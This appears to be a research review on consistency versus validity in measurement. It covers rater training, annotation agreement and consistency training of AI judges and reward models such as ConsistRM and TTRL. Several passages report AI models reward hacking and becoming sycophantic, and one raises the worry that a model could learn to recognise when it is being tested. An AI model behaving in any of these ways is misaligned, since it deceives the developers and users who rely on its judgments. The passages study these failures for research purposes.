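The gender data raise a similar difficulty. In a survey of fifty gender-related traits, abilities and activities, the total of all fifty items had an alpha of 0.85 and correlated 0.62 with gender in held-out data. The ten most predictive items had an alpha of 0.74 and correlated 0.69. The ten-item scale has the lower alpha because it is shorter, not because its items agree less. The formula for alpha implies that its items correlate about 0.22 with each other on average, compared with about 0.10 for the full fifty. The finding is good evidence for choosing items by what they predict, but it doesn't show that agreement between items is harmful.

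Trafimow and colleagues go further and question whether anyone should add up items at all. A total gives every item the same weight, so a weak item can make the total a worse predictor than a good item alone. If one item correlates 0.5 with the criterion and another only 0.1, and the two correlate 0.6 with each other, their total correlates 0.34 with the criterion. A regression that weights the items separately reaches 0.56 because it subtracts some of the weak item, which mostly measures what is irrelevant in the good one. When the two items are almost equally good, at 0.5 and 0.4, separate weights add little (0.52 against 0.50 for the total).

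These figures assume that the correct weights are known. In practice researchers have to estimate them, and with many items the estimates fit chance patterns. When Revelle and Garner entered all fifty gender items separately, the correlation was 0.78 in the data used to set the weights but 0.64 in new data. Grouping related items into six subscales and weighting those instead raised the correlation in new data to 0.69. This kept most of the useful variety and avoided much of the overfitting.

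### The case for items that agree

The main argument for items that agree, made in Cronbach's 1951 paper, is that people need to be able to interpret a score. If most of the variation in a total comes from one factor that runs through all the items, a high score has a definite meaning. Cronbach thought that items with quite low correlations could still produce an interpretable total, so they did not have to be near-duplicates. Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later borrowed two terms from communication engineering to describe the choice. Bandwidth is the range of things a test covers, and fidelity is how precisely it measures them. With a fixed number of questions, a test builder has to trade one for the other, which became known as the bandwidth-fidelity problem.

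A mixed scale may predict well without anyone knowing what it measures. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a test for psychiatric conditions, began with items chosen only because they separated known groups of people. Revelle and Garner acknowledge that such tests needed a new validation study for every outcome and added little to general understanding. Clark and Watson say these tests also had problems when psychologists used them in new settings and populations. When users know what a scale measures, they have some basis for guessing where it will fail.

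Homogeneous scales sometimes predict better, too. According to Revelle and Garner, Lewis Goldberg concluded from a 1972 comparison that these scales were probably the better choice for outcomes that are easy to predict, but that items picked for their correlation with the outcome did better when the outcome was hard to predict. Revelle and Garner think today's much larger samples have strengthened the case for picking items by outcome.

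For some constructs, there is no reason to expect the items to correlate. Neuendorf gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from education, income, occupation and neighbourhood. Status consists of these components, unlike anxiety, which is a hidden quantity reflected in answers about worry. Dropping income because it correlates poorly with the rest would therefore change what is being measured. Neuendorf also gives the example of a checklist of foreign films that students have seen. Seeing one film is no reason to expect that a student has seen another, but the count is still a sensible measure of exposure to foreign films.

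The quality of an AI model's answer is arguably more like status than anxiety. An answer can be correct but badly organised, or clear but incomplete, and a good rubric needs to count each of these qualities even if they rarely occur together.

### A rubric that polished prose satisfies

Suppose a judge marks answers for accuracy, completeness, relevance, organisation and clarity, and adds up the five marks. The judge favours polish, meaning fluent and well-formatted writing, so every mark correlates 0.8 with polish and only 0.4 with the real quality of the answer. If polish and quality are unrelated, any two marks then correlate 0.80, with 0.64 of that coming from polish and 0.16 from quality.

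This rubric has an excellent alpha of 0.95. Its total correlates 0.87 with polish but only 0.44 with quality, barely above the 0.40 for a single mark. The developer wrote five criteria, but they all mostly measure polish. If good answers also tended to be polished, the total would look better in testing, but it would still overrate polished answers that were wrong.

Now the developer replaces the judge's accuracy mark with a check against a reference answer. The check correlates 0.7 with quality and not at all with polish. Validity rises from 0.44 to 0.56, but alpha falls from 0.95 to 0.88 because the check correlates only 0.28 with each of the other marks. A routine item analysis, which looks for items whose removal would raise alpha, would flag the accuracy check. Dropping it would raise alpha to 0.94 but lower validity to 0.43.

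## What happens when human raters are pushed to agree?

People who grade essays or appraise employees are the closest human parallel to a trained AI evaluator, because an employer or exam board can train them, correct them, and drop those who disagree with the rest. Industrial psychologists spent decades testing such training. Teaching raters which patterns of scores to avoid made their scores look better, but the scores were no more accurate and sometimes less so. Teaching raters what good and bad performance look like usually did improve accuracy.

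### Training raters to avoid suspicious scores

Psychologists long judged employee ratings by their statistical patterns, and counted two of these as errors. Halo is a high correlation between the marks a person gets for different qualities, such as leadership and analysis. Leniency is a tendency to give high marks. Trainers explained these errors and told raters to avoid them, assuming this would make the ratings more accurate. But only three published studies of this training before 1981 measured accuracy or validity, according to *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990).

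Walter Borman tested rater training in two studies. In 1975, he lectured 90 managers on halo, the tendency to let an overall impression of someone influence ratings of their separate traits. Their ratings then showed less halo but were not clearly more valid. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), he had 123 students rate videotaped actors in two jobs, using scripts that set how well each actor performed. Training reduced halo, more for one job than for the other, but did not improve accuracy.

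The third study, by Bernardin and Pence in 1980, found that undergraduates trained to avoid rating errors were less accurate than those with no training. A third group had a 45-minute session on the different aspects of the job, with examples of good, middling and poor performance. These raters were more accurate than the error-trained group, but no more accurate than the untrained one. Bernardin and Pence measured accuracy as the average distance between a rater's marks and target marks from a separate sample.

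Bernardin and Pence's explanation was that error training teaches raters a habit of giving lower, more spread-out marks, which helps only if real performance has that pattern. But the skills a job needs may well be correlated, and a firm that hires selectively and loses its weakest workers may have mostly good staff. A rater who gives 4, 3 and 2 to someone who deserves 4, 4 and 4 avoids both halo and leniency but gets two of the three marks wrong.

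Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants to see whether the usual error measures indicate accuracy. The average correlation between the two was 0.05. Even the 90th percentile of the correlations, after corrections that tend to raise them, averaged 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. They advised against using error measures instead of measuring accuracy. These results make it unsurprising that Borman's training changed halo but not accuracy. There is less evidence that error training does harm, though Stamoulis cites a 1988 study by Hedge and Kavanagh that also found a decline on one measure of accuracy.

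### Training raters on a shared standard

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative called frame-of-reference training, which gives all raters the same idea of what each mark means. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical session. The trainer reads out a definition of each quality and describes behaviour that would earn a high or low mark. Participants then rate a practice video and discuss their ratings as a group. The trainer explains which mark the person in the video should have received for each quality, and why.

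Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, compared a similar method, accuracy training, with error training, which teaches raters about score patterns. She randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but affected neither leniency nor accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone. Pulakos had argued beforehand that error training draws raters' attention away from the employee's behaviour and towards their own marks.

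Hedge and Kavanagh found that frame-of-reference training slightly increased accuracy but also increased halo. Anyone judging the training by halo alone would have concluded that it made the raters worse.

Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared the effects of both methods and two others on halo, leniency and accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated it with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though the size of the improvement varied with the measure used.

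Some of this advantage may come from practice. Stamoulis noted that in several experiments only the frame-of-reference group got practice ratings with feedback, and that its sessions were sometimes longer. Stamoulis tried to give all groups a similar format and still found that frame-of-reference training raised both accuracy and reliability. A later experiment, *Rater training*, tested the components separately against a stricter control group. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Teaching the standard made raters agree more with one another but left them no more accurate than the control group. This result is the closest human equivalent to an AI evaluator that becomes more consistent without becoming more valid. It may also explain why Bernardin and Pence's session on the job, which included no practice or feedback, was no better than no training.

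"Accuracy" in these experiments means agreement with experts. Gorman and colleagues used target scores from three graduate students with an average of three years' experience, who rated each video separately and then met to settle on final marks. If the experts share a bias, frame-of-reference training will pass it on, and the raters who learn it best will look the most accurate. Still, in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, a study of essay graders, Raczynski (2014) argues that a comparison with experts is direct evidence of quality, while error measures are indirect because they mainly compare raters with each other. Unlike training towards a pattern of scores, training towards an expert standard requires information about the person being rated.

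### Did psychiatry trade validity for agreement?

American psychiatry ran a much larger version of this experiment in 1980 with DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual. *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (Andreasen, 2006) recounts that earlier international studies had suggested American psychiatrists overdiagnosed mental illness and did so unreliably. The new manual replaced general descriptions with explicit criteria for each disorder and grew from 38 pages to 295. The task force that wrote it aimed for as much reliability as possible and put much less emphasis on validity.

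Andreasen, a psychiatrist, concludes that "validity has been sacrificed to achieve reliability." The task force meant the criteria for a disorder as the minimum for a diagnosis, so they covered only some of its characteristic symptoms. But students learned the criteria as if they were a full description, and many clinicians reduced their interviews to checklists. Researchers gained a common vocabulary, but Andreasen thinks it was probably the wrong one. Nobody can recover the symptoms that the criteria left out by analysing the answers, just as nobody can recover the moods missing from Clark and Watson's fear scale.

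The defence of DSM-III is that nobody can validate an unreliable diagnosis. The task force drew on a proposal by Robins and Guze, who suggested checking whether a disorder runs in families, follows a typical course, responds to particular treatments or, occasionally, shows up in laboratory tests. These checks all compare patients who have the diagnosis with patients who don't. If clinicians disagree about who has it, each group contains people who belong in the other, which makes real differences between the groups look smaller. Low reliability therefore limits validity here too. According to the manual's introduction, most of the criteria were based on clinical judgment and had not yet been fully validated, and many were expected to change with further research.

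Andreasen accepts that the old diagnoses were unreliable and that DSM-III achieved many of its aims. The essay does not compare the validity of diagnoses before and after 1980, so it gives little reason to believe that they became less valid. It makes a better case that the profession treated a provisional set of criteria as final once everyone could apply it the same way. In 2025, a commentary in Psychiatric Times repeated the charge that DSM-III had "killed" the study of what patients experience.

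### How annotation teams reach agreement

Developers use labels from human annotators to train and test AI evaluators. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of such labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who had managed annotators tried to reach high agreement among them. Several said that high agreement didn't guarantee correct labels, but they felt they needed it for other people to accept their data.

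One interviewee's team had studied gender stereotyping in trial transcripts. Speakers in court often interrupt each other, so the team couldn't decide whether an exchange that referred to a woman's sexual behaviour three times should count once or three times. They labelled longer passages, so that such an exchange counted once, because they expected this to raise agreement. As a result, the labels didn't record repetition, although the interviewee believed that hearing a claim five times affects listeners more than hearing it once. The team knew it was losing this information, but someone who later used the labels to train a model would see only the good agreement.

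If annotators disagree because the instructions are vague, clearer instructions can improve both consistency and validity. Another interviewee's team asked people who knew the relevant theory to rate how clear each proposed label was and how well it matched the theory.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons why a label may be wrong or disputed:

- The annotator didn't follow the instructions.
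- The instructions don't settle the case.
- The item itself contains too little information.
- The answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs.
- The annotator is the wrong kind of judge, such as an AI model in a study of human preferences.

Removing labels makes sense for the first and last, but it can't fix vague instructions. Managers often treat all disagreement as carelessness, and some reject the work of many annotators and refuse to pay them. Asking the same person the same question again later would help separate the causes. Someone who changes their answer is probably guessing or careless, while someone who repeats it and still differs from colleagues probably has a different view. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, only 56 of which reported this check.

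Even a team that recognises real ambiguity may hide it during adjudication, the last step, when it chooses the final labels. Three interviewees believed some of their items had no single right answer, but gave each item one label anyway because the next stage of their project required it.

### Discarding disputed preferences

Developers of reward models often discard the pairs of answers on which annotators disagree. How much this improves the data depends on how often the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose two annotators each pick the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 68 pairs and be right about 64 of them, so keeping only the agreed pairs raises the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 94%. But if both annotators pick the same 20 polished, wrong answers, they agree on every pair, so the filter removes nothing and accuracy stays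 at 80%. If they both pick 10 such answers and their other mistakes are unrelated, accuracy rises to 86%, but those 10 pairs grow from 10% of the data to 12%.

In *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, a small team of PhD students removed 15% of their samples because they could not agree on the preferred output. They had already removed 23% because the judging criteria were too vague or too specific. They report a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.701. Removing disputed items before calculating alpha raises it even if no annotator has become any better at judging.

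The best evidence for filtering comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used reward models instead of annotators to check recorded preferences. It kept a preference if two reward models agreed with it and reversed it if they did not. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept preferences and 92% of the reversals. With a single, weaker reward model, they agreed with only 69% of the kept preferences and 57% of the reversals. Filtering by agreement worked well here because the checkers were good, and the developers knew that only because they had asked people.

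*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which trains chat models to be engaging, concluded that preference data with lower annotator agreement can still train a reward model effectively. Three annotators labelled each pair of answers, and the developers trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on all the labels including contradictory ones, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. They reasoned that a model can learn common patterns from noisy labels given by people with different views, but added that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. This is plausible, since two people can find different answers engaging without either being wrong, which is seldom true of a factual question.

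The same experiment shows how much filtering can inflate a reward model's test score. A model trained on unanimous pairs matched 59% of randomly chosen labels, but 71% of the labels on unanimous pairs. Part of the gap comes from noise in the random labels. If annotators must choose one of two answers, every disputed pair splits two to one, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a random label on those pairs only two-thirds of the time. Disputed pairs may also be harder to judge, and a developer who tests only on unanimous pairs will not learn how well the reward model does on disputed ones.

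*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) made a similar choice, based on how consistent people were with themselves. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better," so the researchers tested reward models only on the "much better" pairs. The percentages imply that preferences stayed the same for 34 of 46 "much better" pairs and 17 of 29 "slightly better" pairs, and a gap that size could easily be chance.

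Other researchers want to remove noise without removing real differences of opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes excluding inconsistent annotators, or giving their labels less weight, while treating disagreement on sound items as genuine. This would preserve a minority view held by consistent annotators, but it would still exclude or discount people who waver because the two answers are about equally good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that contradict the recorded preference and trains its reward model on the variation that remains. If one annotator calls the rejected answer "normal" and another calls it "bad," the model learns from both. But the method treats a label as an error even when the annotator honestly thinks the rejected answer is better.

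## How are AI evaluators trained to be consistent?

Developers can make an AI evaluator more consistent by changing how they run it or by training the model. Some training methods reward verdicts that match a known correct answer, and others reward verdicts that match the one the model gives most often on the same item. The second kind needs no labels, but it rewards wrong verdicts whenever the model's most common verdict is wrong.

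### Steadying the output without changing the model

The simplest method is to set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. The judge then always picks the most likely next word, so it nearly always repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. This removes random variation but not bias, so a judge that usually picks the first answer will now pick it almost every time.

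A developer can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, a vote of nine runs picks it 73% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote picks it 27% of the time. Voting therefore makes a judge more accurate on pairs it usually gets right and less accurate on pairs it usually gets wrong. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the majority of 32 verdicts and found a small net gain. Accuracy on PPE, a large benchmark, rose from 59.8% to 61.3% for a judge with 8 billion parameters, and from 69.6% to 70.4% for one with 70 billion.

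When a judge gives scores, developers can average them instead of voting. Averaging preserves finer distinctions between answers, and it produced fewer ties in the same experiments. But 32 runs cost about 32 times as much as one, which is a reason to train the model to be more consistent.

### Rewards that check for the right answer

Four of the training methods described below (J1, FairJudge, TTRL and ConsistRM) use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces several outputs for the same question, and each output earns a reward. GRPO then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, so what the model learns depends on which outputs are rewarded.

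Whitehouse's team at Meta trained J1, an AI judge that writes out its reasoning before comparing two answers. They used 22,000 artificial pairs of answers and knew which answer in each pair was better. For maths problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For ordinary chat requests, a model produced the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. J1 saw every pair in both orders, and in one version of the training it earned a reward only if it picked the better answer both times, so a judge that always picked the first answer would earn no reward.

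This reward raised the share of pairs that the smaller J1 judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% on the part of PPE with checkable answers. But its accuracy in a single order, averaged over the two orders, went from 58.8% to 58.3%. These figures imply that the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, from about 22% to 27%. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders more often, but the added consistent verdicts were wrong about as often as they were right. Results were slightly better on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, where accuracy in a single order also rose by about a point.

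Scoring each answer separately also removes position bias, because there is no order to swap. A version of J1 trained this way was right on 53.8% of the same PPE pairs and gave tied scores on 9.4%. If a coin toss settled the ties, this scoring judge would be right 58.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the comparing judge in a single order, so it is misleading to compare its 53.8% with the comparing judge's 43.9%. On JudgeBench, the same calculation puts the scoring judge about three points ahead, though the benchmark has only 350 pairs.

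*MJ1* (2026) extends the reward for being right in both orders to judges that handle images as well as text. It skips any training pair on which every original verdict is wrong, so the model can't earn rewards there just for following the output format.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix a different inconsistency, in which a judge's separate scores for two answers conflict with its direct comparison of them. For example, DeepSeek-V3 scored two answers 6 and 8 separately, then called them a tie when it compared them. The model being trained first learns to apply explicit rubrics. It then learns to prefer judgments that stay the same when the order, length or formatting of the answers changes, using preferred judgments supplied by a stronger judge. Finally, a "consistency reward" trains it to make its separate scores and direct comparisons agree.

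Despite its name, this reward checks the model's verdicts against stored reference scores, not against each other. A comparison earns 2 points if it agrees with the order of two reference scores, and a score earns up to 2 points depending on how close it is to its reference. Verdicts that match the references also match each other, so consistency is a by-product of accuracy.

FairJudge's scores and comparisons agreed 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the untrained model. Its agreement with human annotators on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, but only to 74.5% without the last training stage. That stage added 2.0 to 2.7 points on all three test sets. Consistency and accuracy rose together, but the reward depended on the references, so these results provide little evidence about training for consistency alone.

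### Training on the model's own majority vote

Reference answers are expensive, and many tasks don't have them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaces them with a vote. The method samples 64 answers to a question from the model and uses the most common one as a pseudo-label, a training label made by the model and treated as correct. Each of the model's answers then earns 1 point if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

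The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 12.9% to 40.2% without using any correct answers. Trained models were also more accurate than the majority votes of the models they started from, so training did more than teach them to copy their initial consensus.

One reason is that wrong answers to maths problems tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is always wrong, giving 12 three times and seven other answers once each. TTRL uses 12 as the pseudo-label, meaning the answer it treats as correct. It therefore rewards the three 12s by mistake, but it is right to give the other seven answers no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit." On AIME, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were.

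A judge that chooses between two answers has no such protection. If six of its ten verdicts pick the worse answer, those six are rewarded and the four correct ones are not, so all ten rewards are wrong. With only two options, the rewards are exactly as accurate as the pseudo-labels. TTRL's results fit this reasoning loosely. Its six main models gained at least 5.4 points on every maths test, but changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. This difference may have other causes, because science questions depend more on knowledge that a model may lack, and TTRL also helped less on harder maths questions.

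When the majority answer is wrong, training on it can make the model give that answer more often, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. Researchers have not settled when training without labels works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), so developers of reward models add safeguards. *GRAM-R²* (2025) starts with a generative reward model trained on labelled preferences, then continues training it on unlabelled pairs, which are labelled by majority vote. It discards any label in which the model has too little confidence, but this does not remove wrong labels in which the model is confident.

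### How ConsistRM works

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, added a memory to the vote. Their method, developed at the Chinese technology company Baidu, trains a generative reward model to compare two answers. The model writes a critique and gives a verdict $y$, which is −1 if the first answer is better and +1 if the second is. Each time a pair comes up in training, the method takes these steps:

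1. The model judges the pair $K$ times (eight in the experiments), and the method averages the verdicts.
2. It averages the $m$ pseudo-labels that the same pair received on earlier passes. On the first pass this average is 0.
3. It adds the two averages and takes the sign of the sum as the new pseudo-label $\hat{y}$.
4. Each verdict that matches the pseudo-label earns 1 point, and each one that contradicts it loses 1.
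5. Among the matching verdicts, those whose critiques are most similar in meaning to the other critiques earn an extra 0.1.

In symbols,

$$s_{\text{now}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j \qquad s_{\text{past}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{y}_i \qquad \hat{y} = \text{sgn}(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}})$$

$$r_j = \begin{cases} 1 + b_j & \text{if } y_j = \hat{y} \\ -1 & \text{if } y_j = -\hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{y} = 0 \end{cases}$$

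where $b_j$ is 0.1 for the most typical critiques and 0 for the rest. An output in the wrong format gets −5 instead. If the two averages cancel out, the pseudo-label is 0 and the pair's verdicts earn nothing on that pass.

Here is how the labels for one pair might develop over four passes:

| Pass | Verdicts for first / second answer | Average now | Average of past labels | Sum | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
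| 1 | 3 / 5 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +1 |
| 2 | 6 / 2 | −0.50 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 / 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 / 1 | −0.75 | +0.67 | −0.08 | −1 |

On the second pass, six of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, but the label still favours the second because of a 5–3 vote on the first pass. The six majority verdicts therefore each lose a point. Plain majority voting would have switched the label, but under ConsistRM's rule, even a unanimous vote on the second pass could only have brought it to 0. The memory of earlier votes protects training from sudden swings, but it also gives great weight to the model's initial verdicts.

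The bonus for similar critiques can matter more than its size suggests. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight verdicts match the label, the rewards differ only by the bonus. If half the critiques get the bonus, this scaling makes the 0.1 difference count as much as the difference between right and wrong verdicts in an evenly split group. On pairs that the model already judges unanimously, training then only makes its critiques more alike.

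### What ConsistRM achieved

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset, and compared their method with training on the dataset's human labels. They used reinforcement learning for both the human-label and majority-vote rows below.

| Training | RewardBench | PPE Preference | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
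| Human labels | 85.4 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 85.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without critique bonus | 84.9 | 64.8 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 85.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM improved on the untrained model on all five benchmarks and had a higher average score than training on human labels. Nearly half of that lead comes from PPE Preference, a benchmark of people's choices between chatbot answers. ConsistRM also had the higher average on three other models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. However, differences of about a point on one benchmark mean little, because the paper reports different scores for the same Qwen3-8B model in another table (79.2 on RM-Bench and 55.9 on JudgeBench).

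The RM-Bench result is the best evidence here that consistency training does not push evaluators towards surface features. RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator can detect subtle differences in content and ignore differences in style. A model that had learned to judge by style should have scored lower, but ConsistRM raised the score from 75.8 to 78.3. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-14B, where ConsistRM scored 77.5, below the 79.3 from training on human labels.

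Plain majority voting raised the score on JudgeBench by 2.5 points but lowered it by 4.6 on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of task. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to increasing bias in the pseudo-labels late in training. ConsistRM's memory seems to prevent much of this. Removing it lowered the average score to 70.4, which is below plain majority voting and slightly below the untrained model. The bonus for similar critiques may therefore do harm when the labels are unstable.

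ConsistRM's pseudo-labels agreed with the human labels 80% of the time at the start and 91.5% after 320 training steps. This could mean that the method corrected labels, that the improving model judged new pairs better, or that doubtful pairs were given a label of 0 and dropped out. The remaining errors did little damage, since the average only went from 73.5 to 73.3 when the team removed the wrongly labelled pairs and trained again.

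The team also tried replacing the bonus for similar critiques with one for token confidence, meaning how much probability the model gives to the words it writes. On Qwen3-4B, the average score on RewardBench and JudgeBench fell from 68.2 to about 65.4. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. They say the model became overconfident in wrong words and its outputs grew more alike. But with no bonus at all, the average was 66.7, so more than half of the drop came from removing the original bonus, and rewarding confidence lowered the average by only about 1.3 points.

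JudgeBench is a poor test of whether consistency training improves judgment, because its scoring already requires consistency. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the better answer in both orders, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes as standard practice. On RewardBench, requiring Qwen3-4B to be right in both orders widened ConsistRM's lead over training on human labels from 0.3 points (80.3 vs. 80.0) to 2.8 points (74.2 vs. 71.4). If accuracy is the same in either order, ConsistRM was also wrong in both orders slightly more often, on about 14% of pairs compared with 11%. J1 shows the same pattern.

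ConsistRM also relied partly on human labels. Before training, the team removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, leaving those it had misjudged at least once. A developer without labels could remove all the unanimous pairs, but that would also discard those the model got wrong every time.

The benchmarks also don't measure sensitivity separately, meaning an evaluator's ability to change its verdict when a small edit makes an answer worse. Testing this would mean changing one number or removing one necessary step in a good answer and checking whether the verdict changes. RM-Bench comes closest, but its overall score combines how well an evaluator notices differences in content with how well it ignores style, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

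### The case for making self-consistency a training goal

Some researchers want to train language models in general, not only evaluators, to be consistent. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training misses some problems because it scores each answer separately. For example, a sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion. Each answer may look reasonable on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares the answers given to two users who disagree. Pres and colleagues use "self-consistency" for any such relation between a model's answers, which is broader than repeating a verdict.

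They propose a function $\phi$ that is 0 when a set of answers fits together and −1 when it doesn't. In one version of their proposal, training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well a model with parameters $\theta$ does on real data or rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that this is practical because checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer, and existing models can do the checking.

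Their framework covers both answers that should change and answers that should stay the same. For instance, a model that learns a new fact should also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact. Applied to a judge, the framework would reward it for lowering its score when someone adds an error to an answer, whereas ConsistRM and majority voting reward only agreement.

Pres and colleagues concede several ways in which their approach could fail:

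- A model could satisfy $\phi$ with useless answers, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself.
- Consistency could make a model rigid on tasks where the right answer depends on context.
- If human feedback defines $\phi$, training could inherit its problems, including reward hacking and a preference for explanations that merely sound plausible.
- A model under strong pressure to be consistent might develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognize when people are testing it.

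Consistency training may amplify sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, but all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, including two meant to make a model respond the same way with or without a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses fragile bad behaviour and strengthens bad behaviour that is already stable. Their models answered questions and did not act as judges, but a judge's preference for long answers could be stable in the same way.

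As their main safeguard, Pres and colleagues propose keeping $\mathcal{L}$ in the objective so that a model cannot succeed through consistency alone. Developers could train for $\mathcal{L}$ and consistency together, or add consistency training afterwards with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Pres and colleagues also recommend using human feedback sparingly and testing the trained models for deception. They want to remove specific inconsistencies that cause harm, not make models perfectly consistent.

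J1 and FairJudge meet the main condition because their rewards depend on correct answers or reference scores. ConsistRM has a small penalty for moving away from the original model, but the only parts of its reward that come from outside the model are the format check and the measure of similarity between critiques.

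## How could consistency training narrow an evaluator?

An evaluator rewarded for agreeing with itself can increase its reward by judging better, but also by relying on features that are easy to score, repeating whichever verdict it already favours, or giving every answer the same verdict. Some models trained on their own majority votes came to give the same answer to every maths problem. There is much less evidence about evaluators, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the pressure for consistency and measures an evaluator's validity at each level.

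### Relying on the easier cue

Suppose an evaluator has two cues to the true quality of an answer, $T$. The deep cue $D$ comes from checking the argument and equals $T$ plus noise. The surface cue $S$ is something like length, which the evaluator reads the same way every time. $T$, the noise and $S$ each have a variance of 1, and the noise is unrelated to the other two. Better answers tend to be somewhat longer, so $S$ correlates 0.5 with $T$. The evaluator's score is a mixture, $wD + (1-w)S$, which gives

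$$\text{reliability} = \frac{w^2-w+1}{2w^2-w+1} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{1+w}{2\sqrt{2w^2-w+1}}$$

| Weight on the deep cue, w | Reliability | Validity | Correlation of the repeatable part with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A little pressure for consistency helps here. Length is a rough guide to quality, but it adds no noise, so giving it some weight improves the score. Validity is highest when $w$ is 0.6. As $w$ falls further, reliability keeps rising while validity drops, returning to its starting value when $w$ is one third. By then reliability has risen from 0.50 to 0.875, so a developer who tracked only reliability would see steady progress.

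Averaging four readings of the deep cue alone gives a reliability of 0.80 and a validity of 0.89. The evaluator can also reach a reliability of 0.80 from a single reading by lowering $w$ to 0.43, but its validity is then only 0.74. Adding length to the averaged evaluator would raise its validity only to 0.90, even with the best possible mixture.

These figures depend on how well the surface cue tracks quality. If $S$ and $T$ were unrelated, any weight on $S$ would lower validity. At $w = 0.6$, validity would fall from 0.71 to 0.64, even though reliability would still rise from 0.50 to 0.59.

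The table doesn't explain why training would change the weight. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in half of its runs. In the other half, it checks the reasoning and picks the better answer 70% of the time. The longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. Developers train the judge by rewarding every verdict that matches the majority verdict across many runs.

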